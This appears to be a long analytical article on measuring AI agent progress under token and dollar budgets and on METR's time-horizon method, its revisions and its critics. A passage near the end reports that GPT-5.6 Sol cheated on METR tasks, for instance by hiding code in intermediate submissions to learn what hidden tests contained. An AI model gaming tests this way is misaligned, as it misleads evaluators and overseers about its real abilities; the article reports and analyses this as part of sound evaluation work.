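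A fixed cap makes results comparable, but agents run out of tokens on the longest tasks while they can still make full attempts at short ones. AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task grew roughly in line with the time a person would take, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1, so a task twice as long needs between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens. In one simulated network exercise that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

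When AISI re-estimated the horizons at 50 million tokens, the estimate for the leading models rose from about 2 hours to about 14. According to AISI's earlier post, the longest task in the suite was 12 hours long, so the 14-hour figure probably involves some extrapolation. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so the trend among models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, which shortens the doubling time by about 38%.

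A fixed token cap removes the effect of cheaper tokens, but it also removes some of the improvement in what models can do with more tokens, so it isn't a neutral measure of progress. AISI now tests leading models at several budgets and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether a model can still complete harder tasks when given more compute. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at both high and low budgets are useful for judging risk. High-budget results indicate what a well-funded group could achieve, and low-budget results indicate what almost anyone could.

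### Dollars, tokens or a share of human cost

Testers who say they used a fixed budget may have fixed different things. Suppose a task takes a person 20 hours at $150 an hour, or $3,000. Tokens cost $10 per million in year 0 and become 40% cheaper each year, while wages rise 4% a year. Three testers each start with a budget of $300. One keeps the budget at $300, one keeps it at 30 million tokens, and one keeps it at 10% of the human cost.

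| Year | Fixed at $300 | Fixed at 30 million tokens | Fixed at 10% of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 million tokens | $300 | $300, or 30 million tokens |
| 1 | 50 million tokens | $180 | $312, or 52 million tokens |
| 2 | 83 million tokens | $108 | $324, or 90 million tokens |

After two years the budgets differ by a factor of three in tokens. The dollar cap suits the question of what a buyer can get for a given sum. The token cap comes closer to keeping the test constant, though a larger model uses more computation per token. A budget set as a share of human cost suits the question of whether the model is cheaper than a person. It also gives long tasks larger budgets, which eases the problem AISI ran into, but it changes with wages and requires an estimate of the human cost of every task.

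Epoch AI set the budget in dollars for FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the proof. It gets one attempt per problem and must stop after $300 or 72 hours of working time. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, and that four other models solved none.

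Epoch also gave GPT-6 Astra larger budgets in a less systematic set of attempts, and it solved three more problems. The cheapest successful attempts on those cost $363, $405 and $617. If OpenAI cut the model's price by 52%, all three would cost under $300, and the same model might score five instead of two. It would probably score lower, because it needed three or four attempts at each of those problems to get a solution at those costs. At those success rates, one attempt at each would add about one problem on average. Epoch spent over $220,000 on all its attempts, compared with roughly $20,000 on the official run, but most of the set, 63 problems, remained unsolved.

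Prices also affect which of the two limits a run reaches first. GPT-6 Astra's successful runs cost about $15 per hour of working time, so $300 lasted about 20 hours and the 72-hour limit hardly mattered. If prices fell more than 3.6-fold and the model worked at the same speed, it would reach 72 hours before it had spent $300. Its runs would then be limited by time instead of spending, even though the test's rules had not changed.

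Dollar caps also make a score depend on developers' prices. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts spending at each developer's standard prices. If a developer hasn't published a price when Epoch runs the test, Epoch recalculates the cost later and counts only the solutions that come to $300 or less. If the price were 22% higher, the $247 solution would cost about $301 and no longer count.

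An agent can check how much time and how many tokens it has left, so giving it a larger budget is different from letting the same attempt run longer. METR makes the same point about people, who plan differently for a day's work than for a week's. To find the score at $1,000, a tester should therefore tell the agent that it has $1,000 rather than extend a run that the agent had planned around $300.

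By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a large set of proofs that OpenAI released that month. Solutions found outside the benchmark don't count towards any model's score. A low score at $300 is good evidence of what a model can do with that budget in Epoch's setup, but weak evidence of what a developer can do with far more money.

### The budget at which people become the better buy

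At $150 an hour, $300 pays for two hours of a person's work. Cunningham, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) built a measure around this sort of comparison. Their *expenditure horizon* is the sum at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. If s_A(x) is the agent's score after spending x dollars and s_H(x) is the human's, the horizon is

sup {x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)}

or roughly the largest budget at which the agent still does at least as well. The measure suits tasks where agents make quick early gains and then slow down while people keep improving, a pattern METR has seen in earlier tests. It uses the whole score curve, so nobody has to choose a single budget, and x can include the cost of running experiments.

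METR estimated the cost of human effort on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes since May 2024. METR interviewed two leading contributors and had a language model estimate the hours behind each recorded improvement. It arrived at about 16 hours of work for each 1% reduction in training time, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. This probably understates the cost, because it leaves out research that contributors borrowed and much of the time they spent thinking and talking about ideas. One contributor estimated about 500 hours of such background work over the year.

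Six models then worked alone to improve on the March 2026 record, each spending up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, and their apparent gains vanished when METR reran their solutions. The other four had horizons from $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the longest and cut the training time by about 1.5%, while GPT-5.5 reached $2,300 with a cut of about 1%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's, because the rest were too closely fitted to the exact target. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR didn't test the newer Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. METR also didn't measure people working with AI, which is how most researchers use these models.

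Cheaper compute would have raised these horizons only a little. At METR's rate, a person could match Opus 4.8's 1.5% for about $3,750. Unless the agent found further improvements, its horizon could not exceed that amount even if its tokens and experiments were free. The estimate of human cost affects the horizons far more, as METR showed by varying it.

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
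|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold rise in the assumed human cost raises Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold, and the two models' ranking reverses at the lowest estimate. The $14,400 figure is more than METR planned to spend on any run, so it presumably rests on the assumption that the agent would keep its gain without adding to it. A series of expenditure horizons would therefore need restating whenever wages changed or the estimate of human hours improved, and the horizons would not change in proportion to the human cost.

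If agents beat humans at every budget, the curves never cross and the horizon has no finite value. The horizon can become unstable before then, because a small error in either curve moves the crossing point a long way when the two rise at similar rates. METR suggests measuring the agent's own returns at that stage, for example in dollars per 1% improvement. Another option is to divide the cost of reaching a chosen score with human labour by the cost of reaching it with an agent. If a 1% improvement costs $2,500 in human labour and $250 with an agent, the ratio is 10, and halving the agent's costs would double it.

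The ratio is the same at every target only if the agent's curve is the human curve with every cost multiplied by the same number. Otherwise the tester has to say which target the ratio refers to. Calculating the ratio also requires a human cost for that target, which can't be measured if no person has achieved the result.

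## How much progress remains when spending is held fixed?

The leading AI models have become more expensive to run even as the price of reaching any given score has fallen, so part of their progress may come from higher spending. If better results always need more spending per task, they will stop being useful for most work once the AI system costs more than the person who would otherwise do it.

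### Scores at a fixed benchmark cost

Gundlach and colleagues looked for this effect in the data they had used to measure falling prices. They fitted two equations for each benchmark:

logit(score) = α + β · t

logit(score) = α′ + β′ · t + γ · log(cost)

In these equations, t is time in years and cost is the price of running the benchmark on a given model. The first equation gives β, the yearly improvement in scores without adjusting for cost. The second gives β′, the yearly improvement among models that cost the same to test. If β′ is much smaller than β, much of the improvement coincided with higher spending.

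On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, scores rose by 1.30 logits a year, but by about half as much, 0.68, at a fixed cost. A score of 50% would rise in a year to 79% at the first rate and 66% at the second. Holding cost fixed made less difference on the other two benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Price records | Yearly gain (logits) | Yearly gain at fixed cost | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
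| GPQA Diamond | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 52% |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 42 | 2.60 | 2.20 | 85% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 13 | 1.10 | 0.89 | 81% |

These figures come from the study's main sample, which excludes models that earlier ones had outperformed. With every model included, about 60% of the gain on GPQA Diamond remained. The software estimates are too imprecise to show whether cost made a difference.

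The gap between the two rates equals γ times the yearly growth in log cost, so it can be large because scores respond strongly to spending or because spending grew quickly. Gundlach and colleagues don't state the base of their logarithm, but their coefficients match their separate estimates of price declines if the base is 10. If so, a tenfold higher cost went with a gain of 0.57 logits on GPQA Diamond, and the cost of the models in the sample must have risen about 12-fold a year to produce the gap. On the mock AIME, a tenfold higher cost went with a gain of 1.5 logits, but costs only about doubled each year. The GPQA Diamond gap therefore seems to come from fast growth in spending rather than unusual sensitivity to it. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that mathematics and software scores benefited more from reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, which doesn't directly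 raise the cost of running a model.

They also plotted the best score available below various price limits. On GPQA Diamond, progress under a given price limit had flattened. On the mock AIME, a model that cost $0.10 to test did about as well as one that cost $1.00 to test had done three months earlier.

"Two thirds" is also a fair summary of the GPQA Diamond result, alongside "half". Gundlach and colleagues separately analyzed the seven models that set a new record when they appeared. These models' scores rose by 1.00 a year, and controlling for cost didn't change that rate. Seven models are too few to settle much, but the halving doesn't appear among them. The fixed-cost rate of 0.68 is about two thirds of the record-setters' rate.

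The regression also can't show what would happen if a developer kept the same model and spent less on each question. A model may cost more because it is larger or because it reasons for longer, and controlling for cost removes the benefit of both. A fixed budget buys more computation each year as hardware gets cheaper, and Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware costs fall 30% a year. If the tester cut the budget at that rate to hold computation fixed, and the link between cost and score were causal, the yearly gain on GPQA Diamond would drop from 0.68 to about 0.59.

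The highest score can cost much more than one slightly below it. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested agents on AI research and development tasks in June and July 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 0.790, and cost an average of $89.90 per attempt, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 for $16.50. A $20 limit on average cost would have excluded Opus 4.7 and lowered the best available score by 0.018. Because the tests cover only one period, they can't show how quickly the best score under $20 has been rising.

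### Ord's hourly cost

In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord raised the same issue about agents. METR had found that agents' time horizon, the length of task they complete half the time, was growing exponentially, and Ord asked how the cost of those tasks had changed.

His measure, *hourly cost*, is the cost of running an agent on a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the hours a person would need for that task. The agent's own working time isn't counted. If running an agent costs $20 on a task that takes a person two hours, its hourly cost is $10. If the horizon and the cost per task both triple, the hourly cost stays the same. If the cost per task grows faster than the horizon, the hourly cost rises, and agents at the limit of their ability become less competitive with people.

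Ord took his figures from a METR chart that plotted the time horizon each model had reached against the money spent so far. He marked two points on each curve. The *sweet spot* is where the hourly cost is lowest. Up to that point, doubling the spending more than doubles the length of task the agent can complete, and beyond it the return is smaller. The *saturation point* is where the plateau starts and spending 10% more lengthens the task by only 1%. Ord acknowledged that this cut-off is somewhat arbitrary.

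On the same chart, human software engineers cost about $120 an hour at best. At their sweet spots, o3 cost $40 an hour, and Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $0.40. Grok 4's cost rose to $13 an hour at the start of its final plateau, and o3's rose to $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or roughly $10 and $240 per task. The longer task therefore cost about 25 times as much, though it was less than three times as long.

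Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord concluded that METR's trend came partly from unsustainable growth in inference spending, and that practical use of agents would fall further behind the headline horizons. He called the evidence moderate. The chart covered few models, and he didn't plot hourly cost against release date or fit a trend. He also suspected that METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's models from the price of o1, in which case their true costs might be several times lower.

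Failed attempts make these costs harder to interpret, since half of the attempts at the 50% horizon fail. If every retry had the same chance of success, a buyer would need two attempts on average, and o3's cost would rise from $350 to $700 per hour of human work, but the chance of success varies by task. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and always failed on another third. A buyer who kept retrying would waste money on the tasks the agent always fails.

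Failed attempts can account for most of the cost. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, between 83% and 99% of each model's total cost went to tasks it never solved. GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate, and running the whole benchmark on it cost about $30,600, roughly six times as much as on GPT-5.6 Sol. Its average cost was $101 per solved task and $664 per unsolved task. A customer who couldn't tell in advance which tasks would fail would have to pay for all of them, so counting only the successes would understate the cost.

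### Larger tasks or higher spending

An agent may spend more because it uses more compute on work of the same size, or because the work is larger. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, argued that only the first should count as progress due to inference scaling. Because a person also costs more for a day's work than for an hour's, he proposed measuring an agent's spending as a fraction of what a person would cost on the same task.

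Take an older agent and two possible successors, with human labour at $120 an hour.

| Agent | Longest task | Human cost | Agent's cost | Share of human cost | Hourly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 1 hour | $120 | $12 | 10% | $12 |
| Successor A | 4 hours | $480 | $48 | 10% | $12 |
| Successor B | 4 hours | $480 | $240 | 50% | $60 |

Both successors spend more than $12 to handle tasks four times as long. Successor A still costs a tenth as much as a person, so developers could repeat its improvement many times without making agents uneconomical. Successor B's cost relative to a person's has risen fivefold, to half. Another fivefold rise would make it two and a half times as expensive as a person.

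Greenblatt's share of human cost is Ord's hourly cost divided by the human wage, so both describe the same quantity. They disagree about whether it is rising and about which part of an agent's curve to look at. Greenblatt expects an agent's cost to grow roughly in proportion to task length, as a person's does, up to some point and then much faster. He thinks better models do the same work slightly more cheaply and, above all, stay in the proportional range for longer. He suspected that most progress in 2025 was of this kind. He named the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a likely exception, where developers had probably learned to use far more compute relative to human cost. His graphs illustrate the idea with invented data, so they aren't evidence for it.

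Ord replied that the early part of METR's curves looked even better than Greenblatt had assumed. On some of them, the time horizon grew as roughly the fifth power of spending, so doubling spending would make the horizon about 32 times as long. But the curves for several of OpenAI's models crossed, so the newer model was cheaper at some task lengths and more expensive at others. Ord also noted that a newer model could be cheaper at every task length and still have a higher hourly cost at its sweet spot, because that spot had moved to longer tasks.

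Greenblatt then raised a problem with the curves, which Ord accepted. METR had given each agent a large budget and recorded its progress at each level of spending, so the low-budget end of each curve shows a large-budget run partway through, rather than a run planned for a small budget. Greenblatt thought this made GPT-5 look worse at low cost, because the model left part of the work until its budget was nearly gone. The curves are therefore not Pareto frontiers, meaning they don't show the best performance available at each cost.

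This error makes agents look more expensive than they need to be, so Ord's hourly costs are probably too high. It would also exaggerate the rise in cost if newer agents were more likely to plan around the whole budget. If it affected old and new agents equally, the trend could still be right despite the inflated costs.

### How far agents are below human cost

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025), METR's original time-horizon study, provides some direct evidence on the ratio of agent cost to human cost. It priced human experts at $143.61 an hour, based on the salary of a Google engineer. More than 80% of the agents' successful runs cost less than 10% of what a person would have cost. Most of the models also stopped improving well before they reached their token limits.

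If an agent costs 10% as much as a person, its relative cost can rise tenfold before the two cost the same. That would take about two years if the ratio tripled each year, and would never happen if the agent's costs grew only as fast as task length. But Kwa and colleagues counted only successful runs, many of them on short tasks, so their result is compatible with Ord's much higher figures for agents at the limit of their ability.

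The ratio also depends on which person the agent replaces. On a handful of real software jobs from METR's work, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. At equal hourly pay, an agent that cost 10% as much as a contractor would cost between 50% and 180% as much as a maintainer. Someone also has to check the agent's work, which took maintainers an average of 3.5 minutes per submission. They could have done several of the jobs themselves in 5 minutes, so checking would use up 70% of the time the agent was meant to save them on those jobs.

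### Denain's reply

Ord studied models that were among the best when they came out. In Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain agreed that a task may be expensive when models first become able to do it, but argued that it doesn't stay expensive. Developers train smaller models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones, improve the software that runs the models, and teach models to reach an answer in fewer steps.

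Denain's example was a score of about 27% on FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach it. In December, GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting used about 5 million. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. He put the general trend very roughly at fivefold to tenfold a year, somewhat slower than the 13-fold that Epoch AI later estimated.

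At Denain's rates, the gap between o3's $350 an hour and a person's $120 would close in six to eight months. He cautioned that below some size, a model may be unable to act as a capable general agent however its developer trains it. He added that small models trained to imitate larger ones seem more brittle and that benchmarks may overstate their abilities, so the cost of real work could fall more slowly.

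Denain also answered a separate argument of Ord's, that reinforcement learning mainly helps models make use of longer outputs and so commits developers to higher running costs. Ord had compared two graphs that OpenAI published with o1. On one, about 100 times more inference compute raised accuracy on a mathematics test from around 20% to around 80%. On the other, 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from around 33% to around 66%, or about half as far. Ord concluded that matching the gain from inference would take two such increases in reinforcement learning, or 10,000 times as much. Denain thought this was too much to conclude from a few points on graphs whose horizontal axes had no numbers. He pointed to later research in which one method of reinforcement learning improved scores more than twice as steeply as another, though at a much smaller scale.

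The lag that Ord predicted could grow even as costs fall. Suppose an agent's cost for a newly possible task starts at eight times the human cost and falls eightfold each year. It will match the human cost after 12 months. If the tasks that become possible a year later start at 16 times the human cost and get cheaper at the same rate, they will take 16 months. The two groups of tasks would become possible 12 months apart but match the human cost 16 months apart. Each task's high cost would be temporary, as Denain argues, but practical use would still fall further behind, as Ord predicted. Whether this happens depends on whether the starting ratio to human cost is really rising, which Greenblatt doubts.

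### Fixed dollars and a fixed share of human cost

Progress can be slow at a fixed dollar cost but fast at a fixed share of human cost. In the example of the two successors, a $12 limit would have stopped both from doing the four-hour task. A limit of 10% of human cost would have allowed successor A to do it, because that limit is higher for longer tasks. The choice of limit matters a great deal for software agents because they attempt longer work every year.

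The choice between the two limits matters much less on GPQA Diamond. The questions don't change and people take about as long to answer them as before, so the limits differ only if wages change. The rising cost per question on that test is therefore growth in relative spending, the kind Greenblatt wanted to isolate. But spending started very low. In Roodman and Bye's example, o3 cost $0.30 per question, which would buy nine seconds of human work at $120 an hour. Even if higher spending accounted for half of the gain in scores, it could keep growing for a long time before it mattered commercially.

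Gundlach and colleagues also used different units from METR. They measured gains in logits on a fixed set of questions, while METR measures the length of tasks. If a score improves half as fast, the time horizon won't necessarily take twice as long to double. The GPQA Diamond result is good evidence that spending contributed to progress on that test, but it can't be used to correct METR's trend.

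A commenter on Redwood Research's copy of Greenblatt's post suggested checking whether costs double faster than time horizons. This is a sound test, but METR's existing spending totals aren't enough to settle the question. METR ran each model until its performance had clearly stopped improving, so some totals include a lot of spending that didn't improve performance.

A better test would run old and new agents on the same tasks at several budgets, such as 3%, 10% and 30% of what a human would cost, and tell each agent its budget before it starts. If the time horizon at 10% grew as fast as the horizon with no limit, higher relative spending would explain little of the trend. If it grew much more slowly, Ord's concern would be justified. The testers would have to decide whether to limit spending on each task or average spending across tasks. METR (2026) points out that an agent faces a different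 problem if it can shift money from easy tasks to hard ones.

The testers would also need to count all costs, including failed attempts, checking and any experiments the agent runs. In the NanoGPT test, METR found that experiments made up around 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so counting only tokens would have missed most of the spending. They would need to record token use when each model comes out and again later, to avoid the gap that left Zhu's series for completed tasks inconclusive. For the newest agents, they would first need longer tasks with known human costs, because METR considers its own measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

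## Is human working time a stable measure of task difficulty?

A task that took a programmer four hours in 2024 can stay on record as a four-hour task however far the price of computation falls. Human time also puts very different tasks on one scale. METR's original tasks range from picking out a shell script in a list of files, which takes a person 3 seconds, to speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, which takes 8 hours. A single benchmark can't compare models of very different ability, because the weak ones fail almost everything and the strong ones pass almost everything. With human time as the basis, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* puts GPT-2, from 2019, at 2 seconds and o3 at 110 minutes.

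These figures are *time horizons*: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. They don't measure how long an AI system can work unattended. METR (2026) describes a time horizon as an amount of serial human labour, in which each step depends on the last, and agents usually finish such work several times faster than people do. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, METR explains, because a thousand people could solve them at once.

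### How METR computes a time horizon

METR first pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to finish each task as fast as they can, and times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of 2 hours and 8 hours give a length of 4 hours (the square root of 2 × 8). If nobody tried a task or nobody succeeded, a researcher or outside expert estimates its length. In the original study, Kwa and colleagues had measured times for 148 of 169 tasks. People succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at tasks of a minute or more.

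METR then runs each AI agent on every task several times and records each run as a success or a failure. The last step is to fit a logistic curve, which describes how the chance of success p falls as the task length t rises:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The fit gives each agent two numbers. β describes how quickly success falls off with length, and h is the 50% time horizon, because σ(0) is one half and the bracket is zero when t equals h. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

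t_p = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80%, this is h · (1/4)^(1/β).

The arithmetic is easier with odds, the ratio of successes to failures, which equal (h/t)^β under the formula. Suppose an agent succeeds in eight of every nine attempts at 15-minute tasks and one of every three at 4-hour tasks. Its odds are 8 to 1 on the shorter tasks and 1 to 2 on the longer ones. The odds fall by a factor of 16 when the tasks are 16 times longer, so β is 1. The odds are then h/t, so h is 8 × 15 minutes, or 2 hours. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of h, or 30 minutes. With hundreds of tasks, no curve fits exactly, so METR uses a program to find the h and β that make the observed results most likely.

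Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons but grew at almost the same rate. Since 2019, the 50% horizon of leading models had doubled every 207 days (95% interval: 166 to 240 days) and the 80% horizon every 204 days. They trusted this trend more than the horizon of any one model. If the suite contains unusually hard one-hour tasks, every model's horizon comes out too low, but the growth from one model to the next changes much less.

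### How METR revised its own series

In January, METR (2026) released a new version of the task suite. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. METR also moved its tests to different software. It re-estimated 14 of the 33 models in the old series, including these five:

| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
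| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's old task suite and 5 hours 20 minutes on the new one, a difference well within METR's margin of error. Comparisons between models changed more. From the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 54-fold on the old suite and 91-fold on the new one. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, both released in the second half of 2025, it doubled on the old suite but rose by only half on the new one. Comparing GPT-5's old figure with Opus 4.5's new one gives a 2.3-fold gain, which neither suite supports.

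The doubling time depends on both the tasks and the models in the fit.

| Models in the fit | Old suite (days) | New suite (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 197, with old values for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

People sometimes contrast the 207-day doubling time in the 2025 paper with the 89-day doubling time in this table. These correspond to 3.4-fold and 17-fold growth a year. Most of the difference comes from the starting date. On the old suite alone, starting in 2024 instead of 2019 shortened the doubling time from 196 days to 109, and the new tasks then shortened it to 89.

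METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the suite now measures a slightly different thing. This was a partial replacement of the test, and the 14 models that METR ran on both versions connect the two series. The next change corrected an error that METR (2026) found in March. Its fitting program penalized large values of β, which made every curve too shallow. For the strongest models, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so their horizons were too high. Removing the penalty lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%.

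That correction matters for comparing two models but barely changes the trend. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, and the data since 2024 contain about seven doublings. Even if the whole cut fell on the last model, the doubling time would lengthen only from 89 days to about 93.

### The top of the scale

Long tasks are the weak part of the suite. The January version has 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, up from 14, but METR had measured human times for only five of them, one fewer than before. *How to game the METR plot* similarly criticizes the original suite for having only 14 tasks between 1 and 4 hours long, the range that contained the leading models' horizons during 2025.

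The recorded lengths are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts come within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates come within a factor of 4. A task estimated at 8 hours could easily have a true length of 2 hours or 32. The longest recorded lengths tend to be too high, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if someone overestimated it. When METR tried to correct for the noise, it found that the leading models' horizons might fall by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

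When a model passes most of the long tasks, its 50% horizon depends on a part of the curve with few or no results. If an agent succeeds in two thirds of its attempts at 4-hour tasks and 94% at 15-minute tasks, the formula gives a horizon of about 10 hours. If it had succeeded in 97% of the 15-minute attempts, the horizon would be 8 hours. The better agent gets a shorter horizon because its curve is steeper and reaches 50% at a shorter task length. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled.

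Opus 4.6 was also unusually good at a few tasks that METR had made public. Without them, its time horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it hadn't trained the model on these tasks, and METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", the point above which it considers its measurements unreliable. This lower bound is of little use for fitting a trend, because the horizon could be 16 hours or 60 hours, which are almost two doublings apart.

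Cheating raises a different difficulty. METR (2026) detected more of it in GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in June, than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what a hidden set of tests contained. METR says the time horizon depends heavily on how it detects and treats such runs. Suppose, for example, that an agent solves 4-hour tasks honestly in half its runs, cheats in a quarter and fails in a quarter, and that β is 1.

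| Treatment of cheating runs | Success rate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 50% | 4 hours |
| Leave them out | 67% | 8 hours |
| Count them as successes | 75% | 12 hours |

Counting cheating runs as failures gives the agent no credit for tasks it might have solved honestly. Excluding those runs assumes that, without cheating, it would have done as well on them as on the others.

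In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a version of the NanoGPT speedrun with a limited budget. On 20 November 2026, it published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

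Longer tasks are again hard to time. At METR's earlier rate of $143.61 an hour, four attempts at a 200-hour task would cost about $115,000, and some would fail. Testers are therefore likely to rely on estimates for the tasks they most need to measure. The open-ended tasks may also be hard for reasons other than their length. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. A model that fails such a task because it lacks judgment may also fail a one-hour version.

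### Whose hours count

The time METR records for a task stays the same unless METR revises it, as it did for 26 tasks in January. The human baseline can still drift, because each new batch of tasks needs new timings, which depend on who does the work and with what tools.

Familiarity with the work makes the largest known difference to how long a task takes. On the tasks where METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, Kwa and colleagues found that AI agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore tells readers to think of a 2-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer. If the same ratio held for longer work, a 16-hour horizon would correspond to between about 50 minutes and 3 hours of a maintainer's time.

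This may explain part of the gap between METR's figures and results from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the share of research tasks its agents finished on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve through the middle of each range gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over 2 hours in October. If the task times are for OpenAI's own researchers, who know the code, the October figure corresponds to a METR horizon of about 11 to 40 hours.

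Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's horizons and the forecasts built on them greatly overstate the length of research task that AI can do. Much of that could be due to a difference in whose working hours are used to measure the tasks. But this wouldn't explain his other finding, that at an 80% success rate OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts predicted, because changing whose hours are used multiplies every horizon by about the same number and so doesn't change the growth rate. OpenAI's figures suggest one explanation for the slower growth. The odds of success rose more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattens the curve of success rate against task length and makes the 80% horizon grow more slowly than the 50% horizon.

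In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous author ErnestScribbler tested the same distinction on METR's data and found that a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Allowing for people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

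More skilled people may have attempted the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time, but the author lacked the data to test for this. Suppose the recorded horizon rose from 5 minutes to 5 hours, but the people who did the long tasks were twice as fast as those who did the short ones. The final horizon would be 10 hours if measured by the slower group's working time. The horizon would then have doubled 6.9 times instead of 5.9, and the true doubling time would be about 14% shorter than the measured one.

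AI tools could cause a larger drift. METR says that the people it times generally get the same instructions and resources as the agents, but its description of the method doesn't specify whether they may use AI assistants. Suppose a task takes 8 hours without AI and 2 hours with a good assistant. An agent that solves half of all such tasks has a horizon of 8 hours if people are timed without AI and 2 hours if they are timed with it. If METR allowed whatever assistants were current, the times for new tasks would keep shrinking as models improved, and the measured horizon could stay the same while agents got better. METR can avoid this by timing people who work without AI, as programmers did in 2023. But fewer and fewer programmers work that way, so the horizon would become a less useful measure of how much labour an agent replaces today.

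People, like agents, fail more often on longer tasks, but METR compares agents with a fixed success rate. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead finds the task length at which an agent's success curve crosses the human one. By this measure, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The faster rate partly reflects the definition, because this measure, like the expenditure horizon, can jump after a small improvement when the two curves are close.

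### Is a task that takes ten times as long equally harder each time?

METR's curve assumes that every tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight-line relation with a flexible curve f that could bend wherever the data required:

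log-odds of success = α − β · f(log₂ t)

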